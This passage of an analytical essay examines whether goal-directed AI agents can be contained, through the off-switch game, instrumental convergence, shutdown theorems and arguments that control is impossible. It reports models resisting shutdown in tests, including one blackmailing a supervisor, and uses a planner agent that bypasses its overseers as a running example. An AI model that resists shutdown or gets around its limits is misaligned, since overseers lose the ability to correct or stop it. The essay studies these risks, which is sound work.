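Here π is the human's probability of allowing the action, and E[π′] is how fast that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first part of the formula grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is good. The second part is what the agent would lose if the off-switch worked at random. If the human decided by tossing a coin, the first part would be zero and the agent would have no reason to defer.

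Making an agent as uncertain as possible about what people want would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that builds a robot for customers it has not met. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty about what its customer wants. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more readily but choose worse actions, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

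### What the agent has to be like

Both approaches to shutdown assume an agent that maximises expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results of Soares and colleagues follow directly from this assumption, not from anything peculiar to off-switches. The proofs do not guarantee that an agent that does not consistently maximise anything will leave its switch alone, though it may never try to disable it.

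Utility indifference also requires developers to find the agent's utility function, change it correctly and make the change last. Armstrong assumed that they could read and edit it. Today's language models have no such function to edit, because training shapes their behavior without producing an explicit goal. Armstrong also warned that a self-improving AI might keep the correction but place a higher value on turning against people in situations that the correction doesn't cover.

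The off-switch game works only if the agent already wants what is good for people, is unsure what that is, and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it. The human must also know something the agent does not. If the trustees knew no more about the hall than the planner, they would allow every booking, because its expected value is positive. Deferring would then be worth 7, the same as acting at once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation.

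The agent also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If the planner becomes 99% sure the booking is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will bypass any trustee who errs more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

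That might be acceptable if the agent's confidence were justified. But suppose the planner is 99% sure that a booking is good when the real chance is only 50%, and the trustees err 5% of the time. The planner's estimate is about 9.4 for deferring and 9.7 for acting, so it bypasses the trustees and acts. The true value of acting is −5, while deferring would have been worth 4.25.

Soares and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this mistake. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's "internal satisfaction", leave it uncertain about what produces that satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are unhappy. The AI would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, so objections do not change the goal itself.

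Carey similarly finds that errors in an agent's model of what people might want can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for shutdown methods that rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

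## The argument that goal-directed agents resist their limits

Utility indifference and the off-switch game deal with one limit, the off-switch. Some researchers see a wider problem: an agent has a reason to get around almost any limit that stands between it and its goal. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses actions by predicting how they will affect its goal.
2. The limits on the agent are part of the world it makes predictions about.
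3. For many goals, weaker limits would help.
4. A more capable agent finds options that its designers did not foresee.
5. Therefore no fixed limit is secure against every such agent.

The conference planner, for example, has information that the ballroom costs $20,000 and its card limit is $5,000. Both restrict how many talks it can schedule. It asks the hotel for a discount because a lower price would let it schedule more talks, and a higher card limit would do the same.

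### Agents, and limits as facts about the world

The premise about how agents choose just restates the definition of an agent. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, defines an intelligent system in much the same way, whatever its goal and however engineers built it.

Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would look for flaws in itself, such as circular preferences, and remove them until it behaved like an agent that maximises expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. But Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them, and that fixing them takes effort. So the premise covers systems that people build to pursue goals, but it doesn't show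 that every capable AI will become goal-directed.

The premise about limits is harder to assess because a limit can also be part of the goal. If the planner's goal is to schedule talks using only money the trustees have approved, getting around the cap would defeat that goal.

Omohundro considered a crude version of this, in which developers give a system a revulsion to changing its own code. He expected the system to look for ways around the revulsion, such as building other agents to run the changed code. This seems right when the system is averse only to one kind of act and its other goals still favour the result. A system averse to the result itself would have no reason to look for a workaround, but giving it that aversion is a matter of alignment rather than containment.

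### Why weaker limits would help

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a harmless-looking robot built to play chess will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is turned off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, though nobody gave it any of these goals. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

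Bostrom (2012) developed this argument into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because these would make them more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Most limits on an AI restrict at least one of these.

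Bostrom added several qualifications that later summaries often leave out. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with access to reliable advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one without efficient technology may find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring them. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

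A more basic reason to accept the premise is that removing a limit adds options. An agent that can ignore the new options without any downside cannot end up worse off, whatever it wants. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that there is sometimes a downside, since more options take longer to consider, and having more options than others can cause resentment. The new options also may not help. If the planner's best plan costs $3,000, raising the cap from $5,000 to $10,000 does nothing for it.

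Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the idea precise by imagining an agent whose goal is chosen at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one option keeps open everything another does and more, no goal gives the agent a reason to prefer the narrower one. But often each option keeps open something the other closes off. The planner might have to choose between a contract with a hotel chain and one with a university, and nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what kind of conference it wants.

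Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may not help much in predicting what agents will do. The claim is more helpful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because almost every outcome would then be open to that agent. The premise is therefore most plausible for a superintelligence that could take over completely, and much less plausible for the agents that companies use today.

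### Useful things that agents do not pursue

A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent might do better without a limit but still not try to remove it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

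- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people want money, and Thorstad says it would help with many of his own goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Getting from the first claim to the last requires showing that AI agents will lack such competing values or give them very little weight.

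Gallow tested whether agents would tend to pursue what is useful to them, assuming that we know nothing about what they want. If an action is convergent, a rational agent with random desires should have a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* options. Gallow found three such biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards having more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

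Of these biases, the one towards more choices is the closest to a preference for weaker limits. Gallow warns that it is not the same as a preference for power in any ordinary sense, and it may be slight. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of a bias without its size is enough to identify an incentive but not to predict what an agent will do.

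Developers do not pick goals at random, however. Gallow mentions that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. Training might give the planner some concern for the charity's interests, but rewarding it thousands of times for finishing the job may also give it more reason to remove obstacles than a planner with random desires would have.

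Thorstad thinks claims of severe misalignment need more evidence than their proponents have given. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model can recognise in conversation that an act is wrong and still do something similar while pursuing a goal.

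### Resisting shutdown when the stakes are highest

An obvious answer to the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is that people could switch it off. The usual reply is that an agent would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines whether existing arguments support this reply in the cases that matter. Proponents of the reply need to show that it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent such requests, and pursues its goals competently the rest of the time.

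The argument from instrumental convergence is that staying in operation would help with many goals, so agents with those goals will probably try to stay in operation, and will therefore probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds two gaps in this reasoning. An agent may have several goals, and an action that helps with one can damage another. If the planner wants to schedule talks and also to respect the trustees' wishes, resisting the trustees helps only with the scheduling. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about everything the agent wants and how much weight it gives each goal.

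The other gap is that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including most goals that involve people. Showing that an agent would keep running even then requires assuming that it does not value human welfare, or that its other goals often outweigh the catastrophe. Thorstad calls these strong premises that do not follow from the original thesis.

#### Experiments

Some systems have resisted shutdown in tests. In one fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The most comprehensive study Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

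An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown came before the current task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. He has four reasons for not inferring that they would resist in a catastrophe:

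- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived instructions came from one model.
- A Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Telling them that a more capable system would replace them had the same effect.

These are good reasons, though the point about a single model applies only to the runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted. The DeepMind result suggests that confusion explains much of the behavior. The July incident with OpenAI's agents happened after Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026. It is more worrying evidence that capable agents may work around limits to complete a task, though it is little evidence of how they would respond to a clear request to stop.

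#### Two theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably choose whatever makes its preferred outcome more likely, given several standard assumptions about rational choice and the assumption that the agent does not care about the tampering itself.

Suppose the planner will schedule 10 talks if it keeps running, but only 4 talks will go ahead if someone shuts it down now. Its best option is to block the button, as the middle column of the table shows.

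| Planner's choice | Chance of shutdown | Value before a request | Value after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the button | 10% | 9.4 | −0.5 |
| Leave it alone | 50% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Press it | 90% | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, who prefers to eat whatever it finds on the street but drops it when asked. A request also gives the agent information. In the last column, after the trustees' request, the planner puts the chance that carrying on will ruin the charity at 10%, and it values that outcome at −100. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the planner presses the button itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the button after being asked to stop, which would contradict one of Thornley's assumptions.

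The example works only because the planner cares about not ruining the charity. If it cares only about talks, ruin counts as no talks and nothing worse. Continuing to run is then worth 9, still more than 4, so the planner blocks the button even after the request. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on the agent having some concern for people, while Thornley's conclusion depends on it having none. The theorem does not establish which kind of agent training will produce.

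The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, is about agents in situations they did not meet in training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have made it perform perfectly in training. If a goal favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the values it gives to shutdown and to a state the agent could keep returning to produces a goal that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Since both goals are equally likely, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most a half. With enough such states, the chance becomes as low as one likes.

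Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each of these goals. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson for every object, and leading AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. This objection is persuasive for situations that resemble the training data. Krakovna and Kramar's worry is stronger if training includes few shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that developers might improve safety by including many.

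### Options that designers do not foresee

An agent that wants to get past a limit also needs a way to do it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For example, a novice playing a modern chess program cannot imagine every move it might make. The same program is easy to contain in this sense in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't upset the board.

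Superior intelligence is the classic reason an AI system surprises people. Anyone who could predict exactly where the computer Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. But a less capable system can also surprise people if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of this argument for agents that know facts we don't. An 11th-century householder might understand cooling a room with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool it. Similarly, people might see such an agent's plan and still be unable to tell that it would work.

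The chess example also shows a weakness in the argument. A novice can't predict the program's next move but can be certain it will be legal. A limit can work the same way, by keeping every possible strategy within known bounds, as Moon and Varshney's verified layer does.

Such a guarantee depends on an accurate description of the situation. Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But if the program could use its hardware to send a radio signal, it would have options far beyond the game. Likewise, the rules of chess don't describe everything a chess-playing computer can do.

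The premise is believable if it means only that a more capable agent will find some options its designers missed. Many of those options will be harmless, such as a discount that no trustee knew about. The conclusion follows only if at least one of them gets past the limit in question, and the definition of an agent doesn't guarantee that such an option exists.

### Agents with modest goals

With some goals, an agent has little to gain from weaker limits. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources or improve itself would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

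Bostrom warned that an agent with a seemingly modest goal might not behave modestly. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then use more and more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside for it.

Bostrom's condition that checking has no downside for the agent is important. Suppose the planner wants exactly 10 talks and is 99.9% sure that it has them. It could become 99.99% sure by getting around the cap and booking a spare hall. If the trustees would cancel the conference on catching it, a chance of getting caught above about 0.09% would deter it. Because the planner's goal is bounded, a small expected penalty is enough, but with no penalty it would still have a reason to get around the cap.

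Another approach is to remove the preference for staying in operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid without preferring longer or shorter games. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between them, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that such an agent wastes opportunities. If the planner could schedule 10 talks in a day or 100 in a week, an agent of this kind would choose each length half the time and average 55 talks. The loss could be much larger in other cases. Cullen and colleagues would still give the agent the highest usefulness score, because they compare its results with the best possible for each length, but they acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and doubts that it is justified before anyone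 has shown that shutdown resistance would otherwise be catastrophic. The grid experiments are also relevant to the argument about agency because they provide examples of goal-directed systems with no general preference for a longer run.

### Scientist AI

If goal-directedness is the source of the trouble, one response is to build capable systems without it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals in it. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

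- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has none.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others.
- **Intelligence** covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. As a precaution, their design removes goal-directedness and greatly reduces affordances.

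The design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The theories and their weights determine a single correct probability for any question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Real training would only approximate this, and Bengio and colleagues still have to show that the methods work at the scale of today's largest models.

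A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. If the planner proposes to send an email, and two equally good theories put the chance that it will mislead the hotel at 20% and 0%, the Scientist AI would average them and estimate 10%, whereas an ordinary model might settle on the theory that gives 0%. At 10%, a charity that accepts at most a 1% risk would block the email.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and reporting the results. They propose having another copy of the system refuse dangerous questions. They also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so non-agentic systems would have to keep up with the agents that companies are competing to build.

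A commenter on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. For example, a program that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone uses its outputs to choose moves. The commenter adds that several world models might fit the data equally well, and that a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

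Another participant replies that the danger is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives rapid feedback. An AI trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at the high-risk end, and a system scored directly on its answers would be at the low-risk end. This is a better defence than a strict division, though it supports a claim of lower risk rather than a guarantee of safety.

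Scientist AI is not an agent, so the argument does not apply to it, and it does not show that anyone can contain an agent. It also does not carry out tasks, so a charity using it would still need someone else to book a hotel.

### Measuring and capping agency

If agency comes in degrees, developers could try to measure it and set a maximum. Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose doing this for agents built on large language models in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They measure agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

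The measurements would come from inside the model. Earlier researchers found patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to its beliefs about a user's age or education, and changed those beliefs by altering the patterns. Boddy and Joseph would do the same for each dimension of agency:

1. Train a probe, a simple statistical test, to read how strongly the model's activity expresses the trait.
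2. Find a direction in that activity that raises or lowers the trait.
3. Choose a target level between −1 and 1.
4. While the agent works, push its activity along that direction until the probe reads the target.

The controls are called "agency sliders". Regulators could then require tests before release, set stricter limits for sensitive uses and ban any system above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

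Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs empirical validation. It is somewhat attractive for containment because an outside program would adjust the agent regardless of its goals. Boddy and Joseph also expect readings of internal activity to be harder to fake than outputs. But it is unclear whether a trait as broad as persistence corresponds to a single direction inside a model, or whether the probe would remain accurate for a system far more capable than those the probe was trained on.

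Usefulness and safety also conflict. Boddy and Joseph define goal persistence as adapting to obstacles while keeping the same goal, and suggest that agents running critical infrastructure might need a high degree of it to be reliable. But a safety limit is also an obstacle, so the trait that makes a planner usefully try another hotel after a refusal could also lead it to look for another source of money after reaching its spending cap.

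### What logical impossibility would require

The argument makes it reasonable to expect that capable agents with open-ended goals will resist limits, and to prepare for this. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows designers to counteract it, and Bostrom describes such resistance as likely rather than certain.

Gallow proves a result that rules out the stronger conclusion that every goal-directed agent tries to defeat its limits. If two actions have different expected consequences, each is the more rational choice under infinitely many sets of desires. Suppose staying within the cap gives a 95% chance of a small conference with the trustees' trust intact, and breaking it gives a 5% chance of the same outcome. An agent that values only that outcome will comply, while one that values every other outcome equally and this one not at all will break the cap. Gallow notes that this does not count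 against instrumental convergence, which concerns probabilities. But it does mean that an agent can, without contradiction, have a settled preference for staying within its limits.

The conclusion in the numbered argument is weaker. It says that no fixed limit is secure against every agent, so it requires only one possible agent that could defeat each limit. Agents that like their limits are no counterexample to that. To make it a logical truth, someone would have to add two claims:

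- For every possible limit, some available action gets around it.
- Some agent could find that action and carry it out before anyone stopped it.

Neither claim follows from the definition of an agent. If current physics is right, no agent can exceed the speed of light, whatever its goals. The claims may well be true of the limits that people might actually build around a useful superintelligence. But containment would then be impossible only in practice, and showing this would take evidence about particular barriers and abilities. Some writers argue instead that superior intelligence alone defeats control. That is a different claim, because an agent can pursue a goal without superior intelligence, as a weak chess program does.

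## The argument that a lesser intelligence cannot limit a greater one

Ray Kurzweil's remark that intelligence is inherently impossible to control applies to any intelligent system, whatever its goals. In 2019, the historian of technology George Dyson gave a reason for a similar view. He proposed as a law of AI that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated for people to understand. People may still build such a system, but Dyson thinks their relationship with it will always be "a matter of faith".

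Even if Dyson's law is true, it doesn't settle whether people can limit an AI. A farmer can fence in a bull without understanding its brain. It is also unclear how strongly Kurzweil meant "impossible". *Uncontrollability of AI* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the much weaker "I can't see any way to do that". Rudnick thinks Kurzweil and Dyson are right but have not explained why, and tries to supply the proof in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019).

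### A proof from the definition of superintelligence

The control problem, as Rudnick uses the term, is how people could limit a superintelligence, whether by capability control or by motivation selection. Rudnick's proof has ten steps, which reduce to five:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Solving the control problem means limiting what a superintelligence can do.
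3. If humans solve it, at least one human limits a superintelligence.
4. Anyone who limits a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is.
5. That human is therefore at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The definition requires I(x) > I(h), where I(x) is the intelligence of the superintelligence and I(h) is that of the human who limits it. Step 4 requires I(h) ≥ I(x), which contradicts the definition. Rudnick concludes that humans fail to solve the control problem in every possible world, meaning every way things could be without contradiction.

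The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The definition is hard to dispute. Rudnick illustrates it with a human mind that runs 10,000 times faster than normal. If it had five minutes to make a chess move, it would get the equivalent of about 35 days to think. A superintelligence might also think better, as a person thinks better than an ant.

Still, the definition does not make any particular machine permanently superior. If people slowed a superintelligence's computers until it no longer outperformed humans, it would stop being a superintelligence, just as a champion who loses the title stops being champion.

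The step from "humans" to "at least one human" is weaker than it looks, because a thousand experts working together might match a machine that none of them could match alone. Bostrom's definition doesn't rule this out, since it compares a superintelligence with the best human minds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) largely does, because it requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

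Most of the argument rests on step 4, the claim that limiting a superintelligence takes at least equal intelligence.

### The fungus that controls ants

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a tree and bite down on a leaf. It then grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not their brains, so it seems to move the ant's body directly, without changing what the ant wants. Rudnick therefore compares it to capability control.

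A fungus can limit an ant despite being less intelligent, so limiting something does not always take at least equal intelligence. Rudnick accepts this and claims only that limiting a superintelligence does, so the fungus is not a counterexample.

The narrower claim, that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one, is harder to refute but also much harder to support. If the general claim had been true, we could have gathered evidence for it from animals, people and machines, and then applied it to superintelligence. No such cases support the narrower claim. It also comes very close to assuming its conclusion, because humans are by definition less intelligent than a superintelligence.

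Rudnick admits that this needs a defence and that nobody knows why superintelligences would differ from ants in this way. One suggestion is that, just as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power, perhaps there is a level of intelligence beyond which only an equal can impose limits. This describes what the difference might be but gives no reason to believe it exists.

Another argument draws on Yudkowsky's box experiments. Rudnick imagines a superintelligence at the bottom of the ocean that communicates with the surface only by text. Yudkowsky twice talked his way out of a similar box, and a superintelligence could presumably do whatever a human can. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that the guards also won some of these games. Even if the guards had lost every game, both players were human, so the losses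 would suggest that matching a prisoner's intelligence may not be enough to hold the prisoner, whereas Rudnick needs to show that matching it is necessary.

Rudnick's best support comes from the chess program AlphaZero, which nobody can beat in a fair game. A person might win by taking days over each move while AlphaZero gets minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but Rudnick calls both cheating. Rudnick argues that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, and that if neither side can break them, trying to control a superintelligence is also a fair game, which the more intelligent side will win.

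However, the laws of physics allow both of these cheats. People could run a superintelligence slowly or use other software to watch it. They could also choose the starting position. A beginner who has learned the standard technique can win with a king and a rook against AlphaZero's lone king, because AlphaZero has no legal move that saves it. The analogy is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to win when the two sides start roughly level, but not to think that it must win from every position.

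### A locked door and a battery

A locked door has no intelligence, yet it limits whoever is behind it. Rudnick could answer that step 4 applies only to agents, so the relevant intelligence is that of the person who locked the door. But that person can be less intelligent than whoever is behind the door, as long as the door holds.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, explains why a highly intelligent system can still have little control. He defines control as the set of actions a system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. An agent that could neither act nor communicate would have a negligible effect on the world, even with perfect intelligence and knowledge.

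Rudnick would reply that a superintelligence will find a way out that its builders can't foresee, and it may well do so, particularly if anyone talks to it. But control is logically impossible only if every conceivable method of containment would fail. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Uncontrollability of AI*, makes a similar point against the claim that friendly AI is impossible, arguing that a single counterexample disproves a claim about every possible mind.

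A lack of energy can limit even a superintelligence. If someone built one on a space probe, with a battery that lasted an hour and nothing nearby to recharge it, the superintelligence would stop when the battery ran out, however well it had used the hour. Its intelligence would not give it more energy. Genewein and colleagues write that artificial superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

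### Limits set before an AI becomes superintelligent

Rudnick considers two counterexamples at length. In one, developers give an AI a goal while it is still no more intelligent than a person, and the AI might preserve that goal as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that removed his objection to killing. If an AI likewise refused to change its goal, its less intelligent developers would have limited a superintelligence.

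A superintelligence might also agree to a limit. Rudnick imagines copying a human brain onto very fast hardware and then asking the resulting mind not to harm people, a request it could accept. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to rewrite itself might similarly treat its original code as information about what its programmers wanted, which it could follow or ignore.

Rudnick accepts that both cases are possible and revises the premise again. It now covers only *significant* limits, which have to pass two tests:

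- **People must impose the limit.** A limit that would exist anyway doesn't count. An AI on Earth can't affect anything that light from Earth could never reach, but its builders can take no credit for that.
- **The limit must last as long as the superintelligence does.** One that might disappear at any moment would not remove the threat.

On this view, an inherited goal fails because only the AI's own motives keep it in place. Even Gandhi might press the button if brain damage changed his moral judgement, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in an AI's memory and alter its goal. Relying on the superintelligence's consent also fails because it could withdraw that consent.

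These are good reasons not to trust such limits with everyone's lives, but the proof still fails, because a goal that might change won't necessarily do so. In some possible worlds, no cosmic ray strikes and the AI never changes its mind, so the limit lasts as long as the AI does and passes both tests. The probe's battery also passes them, because its builders chose it deliberately and it limits the machine's running time for as long as the machine runs.

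Rudnick could demand a guarantee that the limit will last. That would be a sensible demand of any safety measure, but it would no longer have much to do with intelligence. Rudnick thinks a still more intelligent machine could limit an ordinary superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could damage that machine or the limit it imposed. If the possibility of failure rules out control, nobody can control anything, however intelligent they are.

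### Aguirre's practical version

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a more plausible case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that people on the current path will build superintelligence long before they can control it. The paper defines meaningful human control by five requirements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioral boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. For the charity, the trustees would need to be able to understand what the conference planner is doing, change its aims, keep it within limits, reverse its decisions and switch it off.

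This is a much higher standard than Rudnick's, because a single lasting limit would meet only one of the five. It is also much closer to what most people mean by being in control. Aguirre gives three arguments that it is essentially unattainable for a superintelligence:

- Control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever limits they started with.
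- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be either impossible or meaningless.
- Competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate work and the spread of autonomous systems all undermine control measures.

The argument about conflict only works if the superintelligence wants something that its limits prevent. As the previous section explained, that is likely for some goals and not for others. The argument about competition doesn't require superintelligence, since a company can hand too much authority to a fairly weak system. Competition may be the most immediate problem of the three, but better rules could reduce it.

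The argument about speed and complexity is the most original because it works even if the AI means well. Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. If she takes five minutes to approve a decision, her staff wait more than four hours. Clark (2025), an Anthropic employee, explains in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff find well-meaning ways to route decisions around her, and more and more of the power passes to the company. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

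The analogy does show that a person could not meaningfully review each decision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the related point that people's thinking speed, expertise, attention to detail and reliability limit which systems they could control, even in principle.

But the slow executive could still set rules that don't depend on her speed. She could tell the bank to refuse any payment above $5,000, and the bank would enforce the rule as fast as the company made payments. Aguirre's behavioral boundaries could therefore survive the difference in speed better than comprehensibility or decision override. The staff might still persuade her to lift the rule, and she would have little time to understand their reasons.

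She could also make the company wait. Luuk tests the effect of waiting in a simulation of agents that search for improvements by testing ideas. An agent of intelligence β picks the best productive idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, it picks a productive one with probability

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

If a highly intelligent agent has β = 0.9, an ordinary one has β = 0.1, and a tenth of the ideas are productive, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.19. The more intelligent agent therefore finds productive ideas about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

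In a digital setting with no special barriers, the highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible improvements required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Because physical tests were slow, even an agent that always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

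Luuk concludes that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems can do and know, and worry less about how intelligent they are. The results illustrate how authorisation can reduce the advantage of speed. But the ceiling of 9 comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence as choosing better ideas to test when every test takes a fixed time. The simulated agents also can't bypass the authorisation or persuade anyone to waive it. Luuk acknowledges that his argument is weaker in purely digital work, where tests are quick.

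Aguirre allows that developers might in theory build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems, taking extreme care and expanding its abilities gradually. This would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His conclusion is therefore about what people are likely to manage, and it depends partly on how fast AI improves and what companies and governments do.

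### Limits that bind a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, researchers at the think tank RAND, start instead by asking what even a superintelligence couldn't do. They propose building safeguards on limits from computation, information theory and the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis and say that "perfect containment may never exist".

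They borrow their method from security engineering. Engineers start with building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, combine them into protocols, and add working practices that people can follow. They also write down exactly what they assume the attacker can do, so that anyone can check whether a safeguard still works against a stronger attacker.

In their main example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As they assume greater abilities for AIvan, the defenders add protections:

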